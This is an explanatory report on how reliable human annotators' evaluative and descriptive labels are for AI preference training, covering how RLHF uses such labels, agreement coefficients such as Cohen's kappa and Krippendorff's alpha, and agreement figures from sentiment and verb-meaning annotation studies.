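# Reliability of evaluative and descriptive human labels in preference data for AI training

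## Preference labels and the two kinds of question annotators answer

Preference data are records of human choices between the outputs of an AI system. An *annotator* reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response, and the developer stores that choice as a *preference label*. Developers train chat assistants partly on these labels, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators are often crowd workers paid to answer set questions about texts, images or AI responses.

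Annotators also answer other questions, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, whether a film review is favourable, or whether an object in a story broke. Answers to questions about what is the case are *descriptive labels*. Answers to questions about how good, bad, pleasant or acceptable something is are *evaluative labels*. A preference label is evaluative because it judges one thing to be better than another. If people agree less on evaluative questions than on descriptive ones, RLHF relies on the less reliable kind of label, and it might be better for developers to ask annotators something else. Whether people do agree less is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one distinguishes the two kinds of question.

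### One label, from the choice to the trained system

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how much style matters in a response with the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response bluntly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other opens with sympathy, suggests a single practice run and says it is fine to rest. Suppose a developer shows both to an annotator and asks which is better.

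An annotator who picks the warm response may have had more than two options. Some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. According to Lambert, the developers then reduced the answer to a binary signal. The training data therefore includes the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not how strongly the annotator preferred her choice or why, since her reason was never recorded.

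The developer gathers such records across many prompts and annotators and uses them to train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score for any response. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, using a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator would pick the first response. One label slightly raises the scores of responses that share whatever distinguished the warm response from the blunt one. That could be the sympathy, but it could also be the length, since the warm response is longer.

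In the next step, reinforcement learning, the chat model generates several responses to each prompt in a new batch, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. No annotator has to look at these responses. One person's judgement about a nervous speaker therefore slightly influences replies to people asking about their tax returns. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the chat model directly on the pairs, but they start from the same labels.

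Lambert points out that a "chosen" response is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list what the procedure assumes: that the annotator has a preference at all, that the task captures it, and that pooling many annotators' labels recovers the true signal where they disagree. They find these assumptions reasonable when one response is plainly better, but doubt them for vaguer or more value-laden comparisons, where even "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The two responses to the panicking speaker differ in roughly this way, so an annotator could pick either one without having misread anything.

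### A broken vase

A very short story is enough to show the difference between the two kinds of question.

> Tom dropped his aunt's vase on the kitchen tiles, and it broke. His aunt was relieved.

The correct answer to "Did the vase change physically?" is "yes." An annotator who answers "no" has misread the story or clicked the wrong button, and pointing to the words "it broke" should settle the matter.

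The story does little to settle the second question, whether the outcome was good. The aunt may have hated the vase for years, or it may have been the last thing her mother made, which would make her relief a bit shocking. More facts would help, but two annotators could agree on every fact, including her relief, and still disagree about whether it is good that the vase is gone, because one gives more weight to the owner's feelings and the other to the loss of a fine object. It isn't obvious that either is mistaken. Counts of disagreements are therefore hard to compare across the two questions, since a disagreement on the first is probably an error, while on the second it may be two people accurately reporting different views.

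The question "Does the text express positive feeling?" is harder to classify. Most annotators would probably say yes, because the text says the aunt is relieved and relief is a pleasant feeling. But the narrator reports the accident without any feeling, and Tom's state of mind is unclear. The question doesn't specify whose feeling counts, so the annotator has to decide that before answering.

### Two tasks under the name of sentiment

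Language researchers have collected labels of this third sort for decades through *sentiment annotation*, in which annotators mark a text as positive, negative or neutral. Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, observes that this instruction works for simple sentences but leaves annotators unsure about many others, because it does not separate the speaker's emotional state, the speaker's opinion of some target, and the goodness or badness of the event. For example, a politician who tweets about a rival's past misdeeds may have a low opinion of the rival but be delighted by the news. The sentence "The war has created millions of refugees" describes something terrible but does not show how the writer feels.

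Mohammad's simpler remedy is to ask annotators what kind of language the speaker is using, and to tell them that their answer shouldn't depend on whether they agree with the speaker. For example, "Evolution makes no sense" is negative language whatever the annotator thinks of evolution. The longer remedy is to ask separate questions about the speaker's emotional state, the speaker's attitude to the target, and how most people regard the target. For the vase story, annotators would mark the narrator's emotional state as unknown, while most people would presumably regard a broken vase as bad.

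Other projects give similar instructions. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) reproduces the instructions for DynaSent, a dataset of sentences from reviews, in which annotators decide whether a sentence conveys its author's positive or negative evaluation. "The book is 972 pages long" counts as having no sentiment, even if the annotator dislikes long books. Under the guidelines in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators should take the speaker's point of view. In all these cases the task is descriptive, because the annotator reports someone else's evaluation.

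Readers' answers to a descriptive question, such as what emotion a writer felt, can be partly checked against the writer's own answer. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) did this with 2,640 snippets from Vent, a collection of texts whose writers had labelled their own emotions. Five readers labelled each snippet. On a scale from 0 to 1, their labels scored 0.383 at predicting the writers' labels for broad categories of emotion, and a model scored 0.395. Readers often missed the emotion the writer had reported, although writers may mislabel themselves. The result suggests that descriptive questions are not always easy to answer.

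In the second kind of sentiment task, annotators give their own reaction. *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of texts with emotion ratings, uses separate tasks for the emotion the author expresses and the emotion the text evokes in a reader. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) reports that Haider and colleagues, in their research on poetry, told annotators to label the emotion the reader perceives, not the one the author or a character expresses. Even when a task is about the reader's emotion, the instructions can lead annotators to describe a reaction instead of giving their own. *EmoBank*'s annotators rated the emotion of an average reader instead of their own, a change its designers made partly to have more objective grounds for excluding untrustworthy workers. Mohammad likewise tells annotators that a good response is one most people will agree with. Annotators who follow either instruction are predicting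 other people's reactions instead of reporting their own.

An agreement figure for "sentiment" is hard to interpret without the exact question, because annotators may have been asked for the author's feelings or for their own judgement. If a study uses sentiment as its example of evaluative labelling but its annotators reported the author's feelings, it has compared two descriptive tasks. Preference labelling is closer to asking annotators for their own judgement.

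### How large is a large dog?

Descriptive questions pose their own problem because many of the words in them have no agreed cut-off. Two people may agree on a dog's height but disagree about whether it is large. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) deliberately used such words in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They made up four simple rules (an office or school dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum) and asked crowd workers yes-or-no questions about the features each rule mentions, such as whether a dog is large or a meal is high in sugar. They chose features that need no specialist knowledge or guesses about anyone's intentions, but still expected answers to vary.

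Disagreement about "large" is shallower than the disagreement about the vase. A developer can end it by stipulating that "large" means over 25 kilograms, and nobody has to give up a conviction. Stipulating what counts as a good outcome would mostly replace the question with another one. Some words fall in between. One of the features in the forum setting was obscene language, and calling a comment obscene both describes it and expresses disapproval. These words seem best placed on a range from descriptive to evaluative, with "broke" near the descriptive end, then "large", then "obscene", and "good" at the evaluative end.

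The answer to a vague question can also depend on why it is asked. Balagopalan and colleagues gave a second group of workers the rule, asked whether the item broke it, and had them mark the features that justified their judgement. For 11 of the 12 features, workers who had only the factual questions reported the feature more often than workers who were judging a violation. Part of that gap may come from the format, since marking reasons for a judgement differs somewhat from answering three separate questions. Missing context doesn't seem to explain the gap. A third group answered the factual questions with the setting spelled out (for the dogs, whether they would suit small indoor spaces), and the violations implied by their answers still differed on average from those of the group with the rule.

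The researchers suggest that people give close calls the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer might harm someone, but not when it would only be an inaccurate description. They did not test this interpretation directly. All the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Even so, the effect complicates any plan to use descriptive questions in the same way regardless of the consequences of the answer.

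### A different use of "descriptive"

The word "descriptive" has another sense in this literature. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, use it for one of two ways to run an annotation project. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.) In the *descriptive* paradigm, project designers invite annotators to label by their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a survey. In the *prescriptive* paradigm, designers write one belief into the guidelines and ask every annotator to apply it. The terms come from linguistics and ethics, where descriptive work records how people speak or judge and prescriptive work sets out how they should.

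The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" is strongly evaluative, but it belongs to Röttger and colleagues' descriptive paradigm because the answers describe the annotators. Their distinction depends on whose standard the annotator should use, whereas whether a question is evaluative depends on what it is about. Evaluative and non-evaluative questions can therefore each fall on either side of their distinction. A project can let each annotator decide what counts as "large" or define it in kilograms, and it can make a similar choice about "hateful".

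Giving annotators a fixed standard had a large effect in their experiment. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question about personal feeling. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but was given only a short definition.

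| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. The control group had an official-sounding question and a definition but agreed no better than people who were consulting their feelings, so the higher agreement must have come from the detailed guidelines. The experiment was small and covered a single topic, but it shows that agreement on an evaluative subject need not be low if someone first decides the hard cases in writing. High agreement then shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but it is no evidence that the guidelines are right about what is hateful.

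Preference labelling often falls somewhere between the two paradigms. Developers write long instructions, but these can't fully determine the annotator's overall choice. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values. Röttger and colleagues criticize datasets that leave this unsettled, because such data neither record a range of beliefs in an interpretable form nor apply one belief consistently.

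### Where human preference labels are still in use

Human choices are no longer the only source of reward. In *AI feedback*, a language model picks the better response instead of a human annotator. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as a way around the bottleneck of human annotation. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, and an AI one less than a cent. With *verifiable rewards*, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, but notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly does not, so reward models trained on preferences are still used there.

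The laboratories' own documents are consistent with this account but add little detail. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, names human feedback and verifiable rewards as the two main forms of reinforcement learning used after a language model's initial training, and criticises the human judgements for usually lacking explicit criteria. According to Lambert's account of NVIDIA's technical reports, its recent Nemotron models use a mix of AI feedback and human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the training text, but does not specify whether people or models expressed the preferences. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, though companies across the industry still tend to regard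 their human data as a competitive advantage.

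## How agreement is measured and when two scores can be compared

The control group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment had an average agreement of 72.5% but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.15, and both numbers are correct. Finding out whether people agree less on evaluative questions than on descriptive ones requires comparing numbers like these, often from different studies. Some of the differences come from how agreement is calculated rather than from how much the annotators agree.

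### Agreement by luck

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that these percentages do not compare well across studies because some matches happen by chance, and chance produces more matches in some tasks than in others. Two people who choose at random between two labels will match on half the items on average, but with three labels they will match on only a third. Chance matches are even more frequent when one label is much more common than the others. If 95% of items belong under one label, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will match 90.5% of the time on average, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

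*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matches and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance, and kappa is the fraction of that improvement the annotators achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. $P_e$ is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two annotators' rates of using that label. This assumes that annotators labeling by chance would do so independently, and that each would use every label as often as she actually did.

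Suppose two annotators read 1,000 very short stories and record whether an object broke in each one and whether an object caught fire. On each question, their answers match for 85% of the stories. Each annotator answers "yes" to the breakage question for half the stories and to the fire question for 10% of them.

| | Did an object break? | Did an object catch fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 425 | 25 |
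| They differ | 150 | 150 |
| Both say "no" | 425 | 825 |
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

For breakage, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. For fire, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Both questions are descriptive, so values don't explain the gap. If the question with the rarer "yes" had been evaluative, a researcher could easily have reported that people agree far less about values, even though the number of mismatches was the same.

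The low kappa reflects real disagreement. When one annotator says that an object broke, the other agrees 85% of the time, but when one says that an object caught fire, the other agrees only 25% of the time. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is much more common than the other, kappa mostly measures whether annotators can agree on the rare label.

Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme, real case in *TenetBench*, which tests whether AI models will help people breach codes of professional ethics. Specialists rated, among other things, how plausible each test request was for the profession, and one of the three available labels accounted for 98.2% of the ratings. Even the pair of specialists who agreed least gave the same label 94.9% of the time, yet kappa on this scale was 0.000. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one annotator in a pair gives every item the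 same label, because that annotator's labels then don't distinguish one item from another.

Researchers disagree about how to treat such results. Artstein and Poesio defend the low score. They argue that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and that people who apply the common label indiscriminately will also agree most of the time. Anichkov and colleagues decided in advance to use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. On one of their other scales, AC1 was 0.980 and kappa was 0.545.

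The choice of coefficient can reverse a comparison. With two labels, chance agreement in AC1 is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average rate of "yes". In the story example, AC1 is 0.70 for breakage and 0.82 for fire, so the fire question has the higher AC1 despite having the lower kappa. Bennett's S, an older coefficient that treats all labels as equally likely, is 0.70 for both.

Artstein and Poesio seem right that a high score should require evidence that annotators can tell items apart. But a kappa of zero doesn't prove that they can't. For example, the *TenetBench* requests were built to be plausible, so the specialists had few bad ones to find. The documentation for GATE, a software package for processing text, suggests reporting agreement separately for each label alongside kappa. In the story example, agreement would be 85% on both "yes" and "no" for breakage, but 25% on "yes" and about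 92% on "no" for fire, which is more informative than any of the single scores.

Plain kappa also treats all mismatches alike, which discards information on a rating scale, where a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* counts near misses as partial agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement coefficients, describes the two usual weighting schemes. On a five-point scale, linear weights count a one-point gap as a quarter of the largest possible disagreement, and quadratic weights count it as a sixteenth. The two schemes can give different scores for the same ratings, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researcher states the weights.

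### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its original form needs exactly two annotators who both label every item. Crowd work rarely looks like that. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a coefficient that accepts any number of annotators and tolerates gaps in the data. It works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between two labels on the same item. $D_e$ is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item or annotator.

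In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so $D_o$ is 0.4. Their 20 labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two of these labels drawn at random will differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442, which is $D_e$. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or about 0.095, which means the observers' agreement is barely better than chance.

Alpha measures the difference between two labels in a way that depends on the scale. For unordered labels, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical ratings, it is the square of the gap. Krippendorff calculates alpha in several ways for the same set of labels from four observers, and gets 0.743 when the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as numbers. An alpha for a five-point rating and an alpha for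 unordered categories can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to how well people agreed.

Alpha and kappa also correct for chance differently. Alpha pools everyone's labels and treats annotators as interchangeable, while kappa uses each annotator's own rates. This matters most when some annotators are more lenient than others, as seems likely for evaluative questions. For example, two people might judge whether the outcomes of many stories are good and match on 60% of them. If both say "yes" half the time, kappa and alpha are both about 0.20. If one says "yes" to 70% of the stories and the other to 30%, alpha stays at about 0.20, but the difference in leniency raises kappa to 0.31 because it lowers the agreement expected by chance in kappa's formula.

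Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, wrote that their field had largely neglected both this effect and the effect of lopsided labels. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients for judging whether other annotators could reproduce the data, but add that the gap is usually small and shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

Fleiss' kappa, the coefficient in Röttger and colleagues' table, pools all the annotators' labels, so despite its name it extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient, and not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that for two annotators with unordered labels and no missing labels, alpha is nearly identical to Scott's pi, apart from a correction for small samples. James describes alpha in that case as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa, which isn't quite right, as the lenient and severe pair shows.

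Researchers have not agreed on how high a coefficient should be. On one widely used scale from medical research, anything between 0.6 and 0.8 counts as "substantial", whereas Krippendorff came to regard 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Researchers can compare agreement on two kinds of question without a threshold, provided that they compute both scores in the same way.

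### Ratings that hardly vary

Very similar items affect agreement scores on numerical scales much as lopsided labels affect them on categorical ones. Artstein and Poesio show that alpha for numerical ratings is 1 minus the ratio of the variance among ratings of the same item to the variance of all the ratings. If the items are very similar, the total variance is small, so a modest amount of disagreement makes up a large part of it and lowers alpha.

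Suppose annotators rate AI responses from 1 to 5, and their ratings of any one response have a variance of 0.5. In a batch that mixes terrible and excellent responses, the total variance is 2.0 and alpha is 1 − 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. The developer then drops the weak responses. The annotators are as careful as before, and the variance on each response is still 0.5, but the total variance falls to 0.75 and alpha falls to 1 − 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.33.

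An attribute on which responses barely differ will tend to get a low agreement coefficient even if it is easy to judge. This is a problem for preference data because developers often want labels on responses that are all fairly good. It also affects comparisons between attributes in projects such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, where people rate the same AI responses on several attributes.

Ratings that can't separate the responses in a batch are poor material for training a reward model, so a low agreement score on that batch still matters. But it doesn't show that the question itself is unreliable, because the same annotators might separate a more varied batch quite well.

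### One annotator or the average of many

The average of several annotators' ratings can be reliable even when individual ratings are not. *Split-half reliability* is one way to measure how reliable the average is. If ten people rate every item, a researcher randomly splits them into two groups of five, averages each group's ratings for each item, and checks how well the two sets of averages correlate across items. A high correlation means that another group of five would produce similar averages.

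The result applies to averages of five, but the researcher has ten ratings per item. The *Spearman–Brown formula* makes the adjustment:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of a single rating and $r_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings. If $r$ is 0.30, $r_k$ is 0.46 for two ratings, 0.68 for five, 0.81 for ten and 0.90 for twenty. The formula also works when the starting value is itself the reliability of an average. Setting $r$ to the split-half figure of 0.68 and $k$ to 2 gives 0.81 for the full group of ten.

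Averaging ratings raises reliability because annotators' individual quirks partly cancel out. A reliability of 0.30 means that 30% of the variance in single ratings comes from differences between the items, and 70% from each annotator's departures from the general view. Averaging ten people's ratings leaves the variance between items unchanged and cuts the variance from annotators to a tenth, so differences between items account for 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or 0.81, of the variance in the averages.

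Comparing a score for single annotators with a score for averages of several annotators can easily mislead readers. Suppose one study reports 0.81 for averages of ten people on an evaluative question, and another reports 0.70 for single annotators on a descriptive one. The evaluative question has the higher score but is less reliable. Single annotators would score 0.30 on the evaluative question and 0.70 on the descriptive one, while averages of ten would score 0.81 and 0.96, respectively. James makes the same distinction for the *intraclass correlation*, a family of coefficients for numerical ratings with separate versions for single ratings and for averages. When a preference label records one person's choice, the single-annotator score is the relevant one.

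Averaging has limits too. The formula assumes that annotators' departures are independent. If length sways most people, it will sway the average of a thousand people's scores, and that average will look very reliable. An average can also be stable when people are deeply divided. If half the population loves a certain style of answer and the other half can't stand it, every large group will have about the same middling average, a score that hardly any member would give.

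### Other people, oneself and the facts

All the coefficients so far compare different people. *Repeat consistency* compares an annotator with herself, by giving her the same item again after a delay. In the story of the broken vase, one annotator might always side with the relieved aunt and another always with the vase. Each would be perfectly consistent, and they would never agree. A low agreement score can't distinguish this pair from two people who are clicking at random, but a repeat test can. If people match their own earlier answers no more often than they match other people's, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement, and if they match themselves much more often, they probably hold different views. (Measured figures belong with the reasons for disagreement, further on.)

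Accuracy means matching the correct answer, which is different from agreement. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Labels can also be mostly accurate when kappa is low. If 95% of items deserve a label and two people each assign it at random to 95% of items, they will be right most of the time but have a kappa of about zero. Consistency over repeated runs doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Anichkov and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether other models' answers breached a professional code, and it gave the same verdicts all three times they ran it on the same 300 answers. A judge with a fixed misunderstanding of the code could have been just as consistent.

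Anichkov and colleagues' human data show how easily agreement with a final label can be confused with agreement between individuals. On whether an answer violated the code, the AI judge matched the final human label with an AC1 of 0.915, while pairs of human specialists matched each other with an AC1 of only 0.731 to 0.840. These scores don't show that the AI judge is more reliable than the specialists, because matching another individual is harder than matching the final label. Three specialists produced that label, with an adjudicator settling what they had left open, so it contains less noise than any one specialist's answers. The researchers make this point themselves, and add that the result does not show "that either is right".

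Evaluative questions may have no agreed answer to check against, which leaves agreement and repeat consistency as the main things anyone can measure.

### What a fair comparison needs

A researcher who wants to know whether people agree less about what is good than about what physically changed in a story should ask both questions about the same stories. Otherwise, agreement may be lower on one question because its stories are harder to read. In a later chapter, Artstein shows how a single overall coefficient can hide differences in item difficulty and differences between annotators, so either could explain a gap between two coefficients.

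The same annotators should answer both questions, or the researcher should randomly assign people from one pool to one question or the other, as Röttger and colleagues did. Random assignment keeps one answer from influencing the other, since someone who has just called an outcome terrible may read the facts differently. In either case annotators have to work alone, because once they discuss hard cases, their agreement no longer shows how much independent people would agree.

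Comparing agreement on a descriptive question with agreement on an evaluative one also requires using the same scale and the same coefficient for both. A yes-no descriptive question and a five-point evaluative one differ in chance agreement because of their scales alone. The two scores must also both be for single annotators or both be for averages across annotators.

Similar label frequencies are harder to arrange, since the same stories may contain many physical changes and few good outcomes. A researcher can choose stories so that "yes" is about equally common for both questions or, failing that, report agreement for each label. Preference labels are easier to balance. If the developer shuffles which response appears first, each position should win about half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is $2P_o - 1$. Agreement of 70% on preferences then gives a kappa of 0.40, which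 is higher than the 0.17 for 85% agreement on the fire question, where the labels were lopsided.

Two scores are comparable only if the data behind them were also filtered in the same way. If a project discards items on which annotators disagreed, agreement on the remaining items rises automatically. Removing careless annotators can also raise agreement, and they are easier to identify on descriptive questions, where wrong answers to test items reveal them. If a study screens annotators on descriptive questions but cannot screen them on evaluative ones, the screening may account for part of any gap in agreement between the two.

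Both scores need confidence intervals. The usual method for alpha is *bootstrapping*, which involves drawing many new samples from the items and recalculating alpha for each. Anichkov and colleagues drew 10,000 samples, resampling whole tasks because several of their labels came from the same task. According to James, a review by Klie and colleagues found that many dataset papers report kappa-type scores without accounting for label imbalance or sample size.

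The two problems make each other worse. If the two annotators had read only 100 stories, the 95% interval for the breakage kappa would be about 0.56 to 0.84, using a simple approximation. The interval for the fire kappa, with the same 85% agreement, would be about −0.22 to 0.56.

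## Agreement on sentiment and physical change in language data

At least one project comes close to this comparison. A single pool of volunteers answered an evaluative question and several descriptive ones about the same sentences. The project's designers were studying how grammar depends on meaning, so they had no particular stake in the results of the evaluative question.

### Seven questions about the same verbs

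English speakers can say both "Sally broke the vase" and "The vase broke". They can say "Sally hit the vase", but not "The vase hit". Many linguists explain the difference by meaning, because "break" describes a change that someone causes and "hit" does not. To test this idea, Hartshorne, Bonial and Palmer (2014) collected 162,564 judgements from 1,983 online volunteers in *The VerbCorner Project*, covering 641 verbs, each in several grammatical patterns.

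The researchers expected untrained people to struggle with abstract questions about verbs, so they turned each question into a game. In one game, objects and people explode when they touch, and the volunteer reads a sentence and decides whether anything exploded. In another, a Galactic Overlord has forbidden everyone to move for a day, and the volunteer decides whether anyone broke the rule. Six games were about features that linguists think matter to grammar. In the seventh, "A Good World", the volunteer decides whether the event was positive or negative. Nobody had claimed that grammar depends on this distinction, and the researchers included it as a baseline.

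Most volunteers judged only a few sentences, which makes kappa awkward to calculate. Hartshorne and colleagues instead calculated the share of answers to each item that matched the most common one, then averaged these shares across items.

| Question | Average share for the most popular answer | Verb classes with the feature (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical contact | 93% | 4 |
| Physical change | 86% | 2 |
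| Change of location | 83% | 6 |
| Change of mental state | 81% | 1 |
| Mental state | 80% | 3 |
| Application of force | 79% | 5 |
| Good or bad event | 72% | not reported |

The evaluative question had the lowest agreement, at 72%, 14 points below the 86% for physical change. The gap is wider when agreement is measured between pairs of people. Both questions had about seven answers per item, so 86% is roughly six people out of seven and 72% is roughly five. When six of seven people agree, 15 of the 21 possible pairs match, or 71%, but when five agree, only about half the pairs match.

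These percentages are not corrected for chance. Seven people choosing at random among four answers would give about 46% of their votes to the most popular answer. Most items had at least four possible answers, so even 72% is well above chance. Uneven label frequencies are a more serious concern. Physical change occurred in only two of the eleven verb classes, so "no change" was probably the right answer for most sentences, and that alone would raise agreement. But a feature's rarity doesn't predict its agreement ranking very well. Change of mental state was rarer, occurring in one class, and got 81%, while physical contact was more common and got 93%.

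Scores also varied a lot among the descriptive questions. Contact scored 14 points higher than force, which scored only 7 points higher than evaluation. Knowing only that a question is descriptive is not enough to predict its score with much precision.

### Is it bad to break a dax?

VerbCorner gave volunteers sentences with nonsense words, such as "Sally sprayed the dax onto the blicket", so that their answers would depend on the verb and not on general knowledge about paint and walls. This suits a question about physical change, because readers can tell that a dax changed if Sally broke it, even without knowing what a dax is. It suits the evaluative question much less well, because whether breaking a dax is good or bad depends on whether it is, for example, a landmine or an heirloom.

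"Amuse" sounds good and "frighten" sounds bad, whoever is involved. Yet they belong to the same grammatical class, which may partly explain why verbs in one class shared a majority answer only 74% of the time on evaluation, compared with 95% on physical change. Disagreement was probably concentrated in verbs such as "break", "press" and "bounce", which are harder to judge as good or bad without the missing noun. This is a guess, because Hartshorne and colleagues do not report agreement for each verb, but if it is right, part of the 14-point gap in agreement comes from the study's design.

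Two other features of the design affect the comparison. Volunteers picked their games from a list, so the people who judged goodness were not quite the same people who judged physical change. And every game had already been piloted and reworded until agreement was acceptable. *The VerbCorner Project*, an earlier paper by the same team (Hartshorne, Bonial and Palmer, 2013), describes this process for the question about force. Eight annotators reached an alpha of 0.76 on 138 sentences after two rounds of piloting, with the backstory reworded in between. They still split four to four on "The crose smashed sondily", perhaps because some thought the crose smashed something and others thought it got smashed.

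According to SciStarter (2014), a website for volunteer science projects, VerbCorner originally had a single descriptive task about "change of state" that covered physical, mental and location changes. Volunteers found it very hard to keep track of all three, but they could do the task once the researchers split it into three. If the team had published agreement on the combined question, it might well have been lower than agreement on goodness.

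*Semantic proto-role* datasets also contain both kinds of question, but they give only indirect evidence. Annotators rate properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it changed state, location or possession and, in a later version, whether the event was for its benefit. *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling* (2018) gives correlations between a model's predictions and the human ratings. In the later dataset, these were 0.578 for benefit, 0.492 for change of location, 0.488 for change of possession and 0.352 for change of state. The newer model in *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling* (2019) raised the correlations to 0.563 for change of location and 0.444 for change of state.

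Benefit is the closest of the four properties to an evaluation, and the earlier model predicted it best. No model could have done that if the ratings of benefit had been mostly noise. But a low correlation can result from things other than unreliable raters, such as scarce training data or rare labels. In the older dataset, the 2018 model reached 0.778 on change of location. These figures are a poor substitute for asking several people the same question and counting how often they agree.

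### What Connotation Frames measured

The best-known low figure for agreement on sentiment is an average alpha of 0.25, from *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2016). *Connotation Frames* examines what a verb implies about the people and things around it. For example, "X violated Y" suggests that the writer blames X and sympathises with Y, that something bad happened to Y, that Y had some value, and that Y is unhappy about it.

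In a pilot, annotators found it hard to judge such things from a bare verb, so the researchers put each verb in five generic three-word sentences. Three crowd workers answered questions about each sentence, which gave fifteen sets of answers for each of 1,000 verbs. Most questions offered the choices positive, neutral and negative, and some also let unsure workers choose "positive or neutral" or "negative or neutral".

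The table shows how often pairs of workers gave the same answer and how often they at least avoided opposite answers. The *agent* is roughly the subject of the verb, and the *theme* is roughly its object. The last two columns show how many verbs were positive or negative after the researchers averaged the workers' answers.

| Question | Same answer | No direct conflict | Verbs positive | Verbs negative |
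|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's view of the theme | 75.6% | 95.6% | 36.6% | 4.6% |
| Writer's view of the agent | 76.1% | 95.5% | 47.1% | 7.9% |
| Agent's view of the theme | 70.4% | 91.9% | 45.8% | 5.0% |
| Effect on the theme | 52.3% | 94.6% | 50.3% | 20.2% |
| Effect on the agent | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.1% | 4.7% |
| Value of the theme | 65.2% | – | 78.6% | 2.7% |
| Value of the agent | 71.9% | – | 90.3% | 1.4% |
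| Mental state of the theme | 79.9% | 98.0% | 12.8% | 14.5% |
| Mental state of the agent | 70.4% | 92.5% | 50.7% | 8.6% |

Most of these questions are descriptive, because the worker reports somebody else's attitude or feeling. So the alpha of 0.25 mainly measures how well people agree when they infer hidden attitudes from three words, and it shows little about how well they agree on their own judgements of good and bad.

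The questions about effect come closest to evaluation, because they ask whether the event was good or bad for someone. They also had the lowest agreement, at 52% and 54%. Rashkin and colleagues find the column for direct conflicts reassuring, because it suggests that people differ over how strong a connotation is and seldom over its direction. For several rows, this evidence is weak. For example, so few verbs were negative for the writer's view of the theme that workers answering at random, at the rates in the table, would have conflicted on only about 3% of pairs, and the actual figure was 4.4%.

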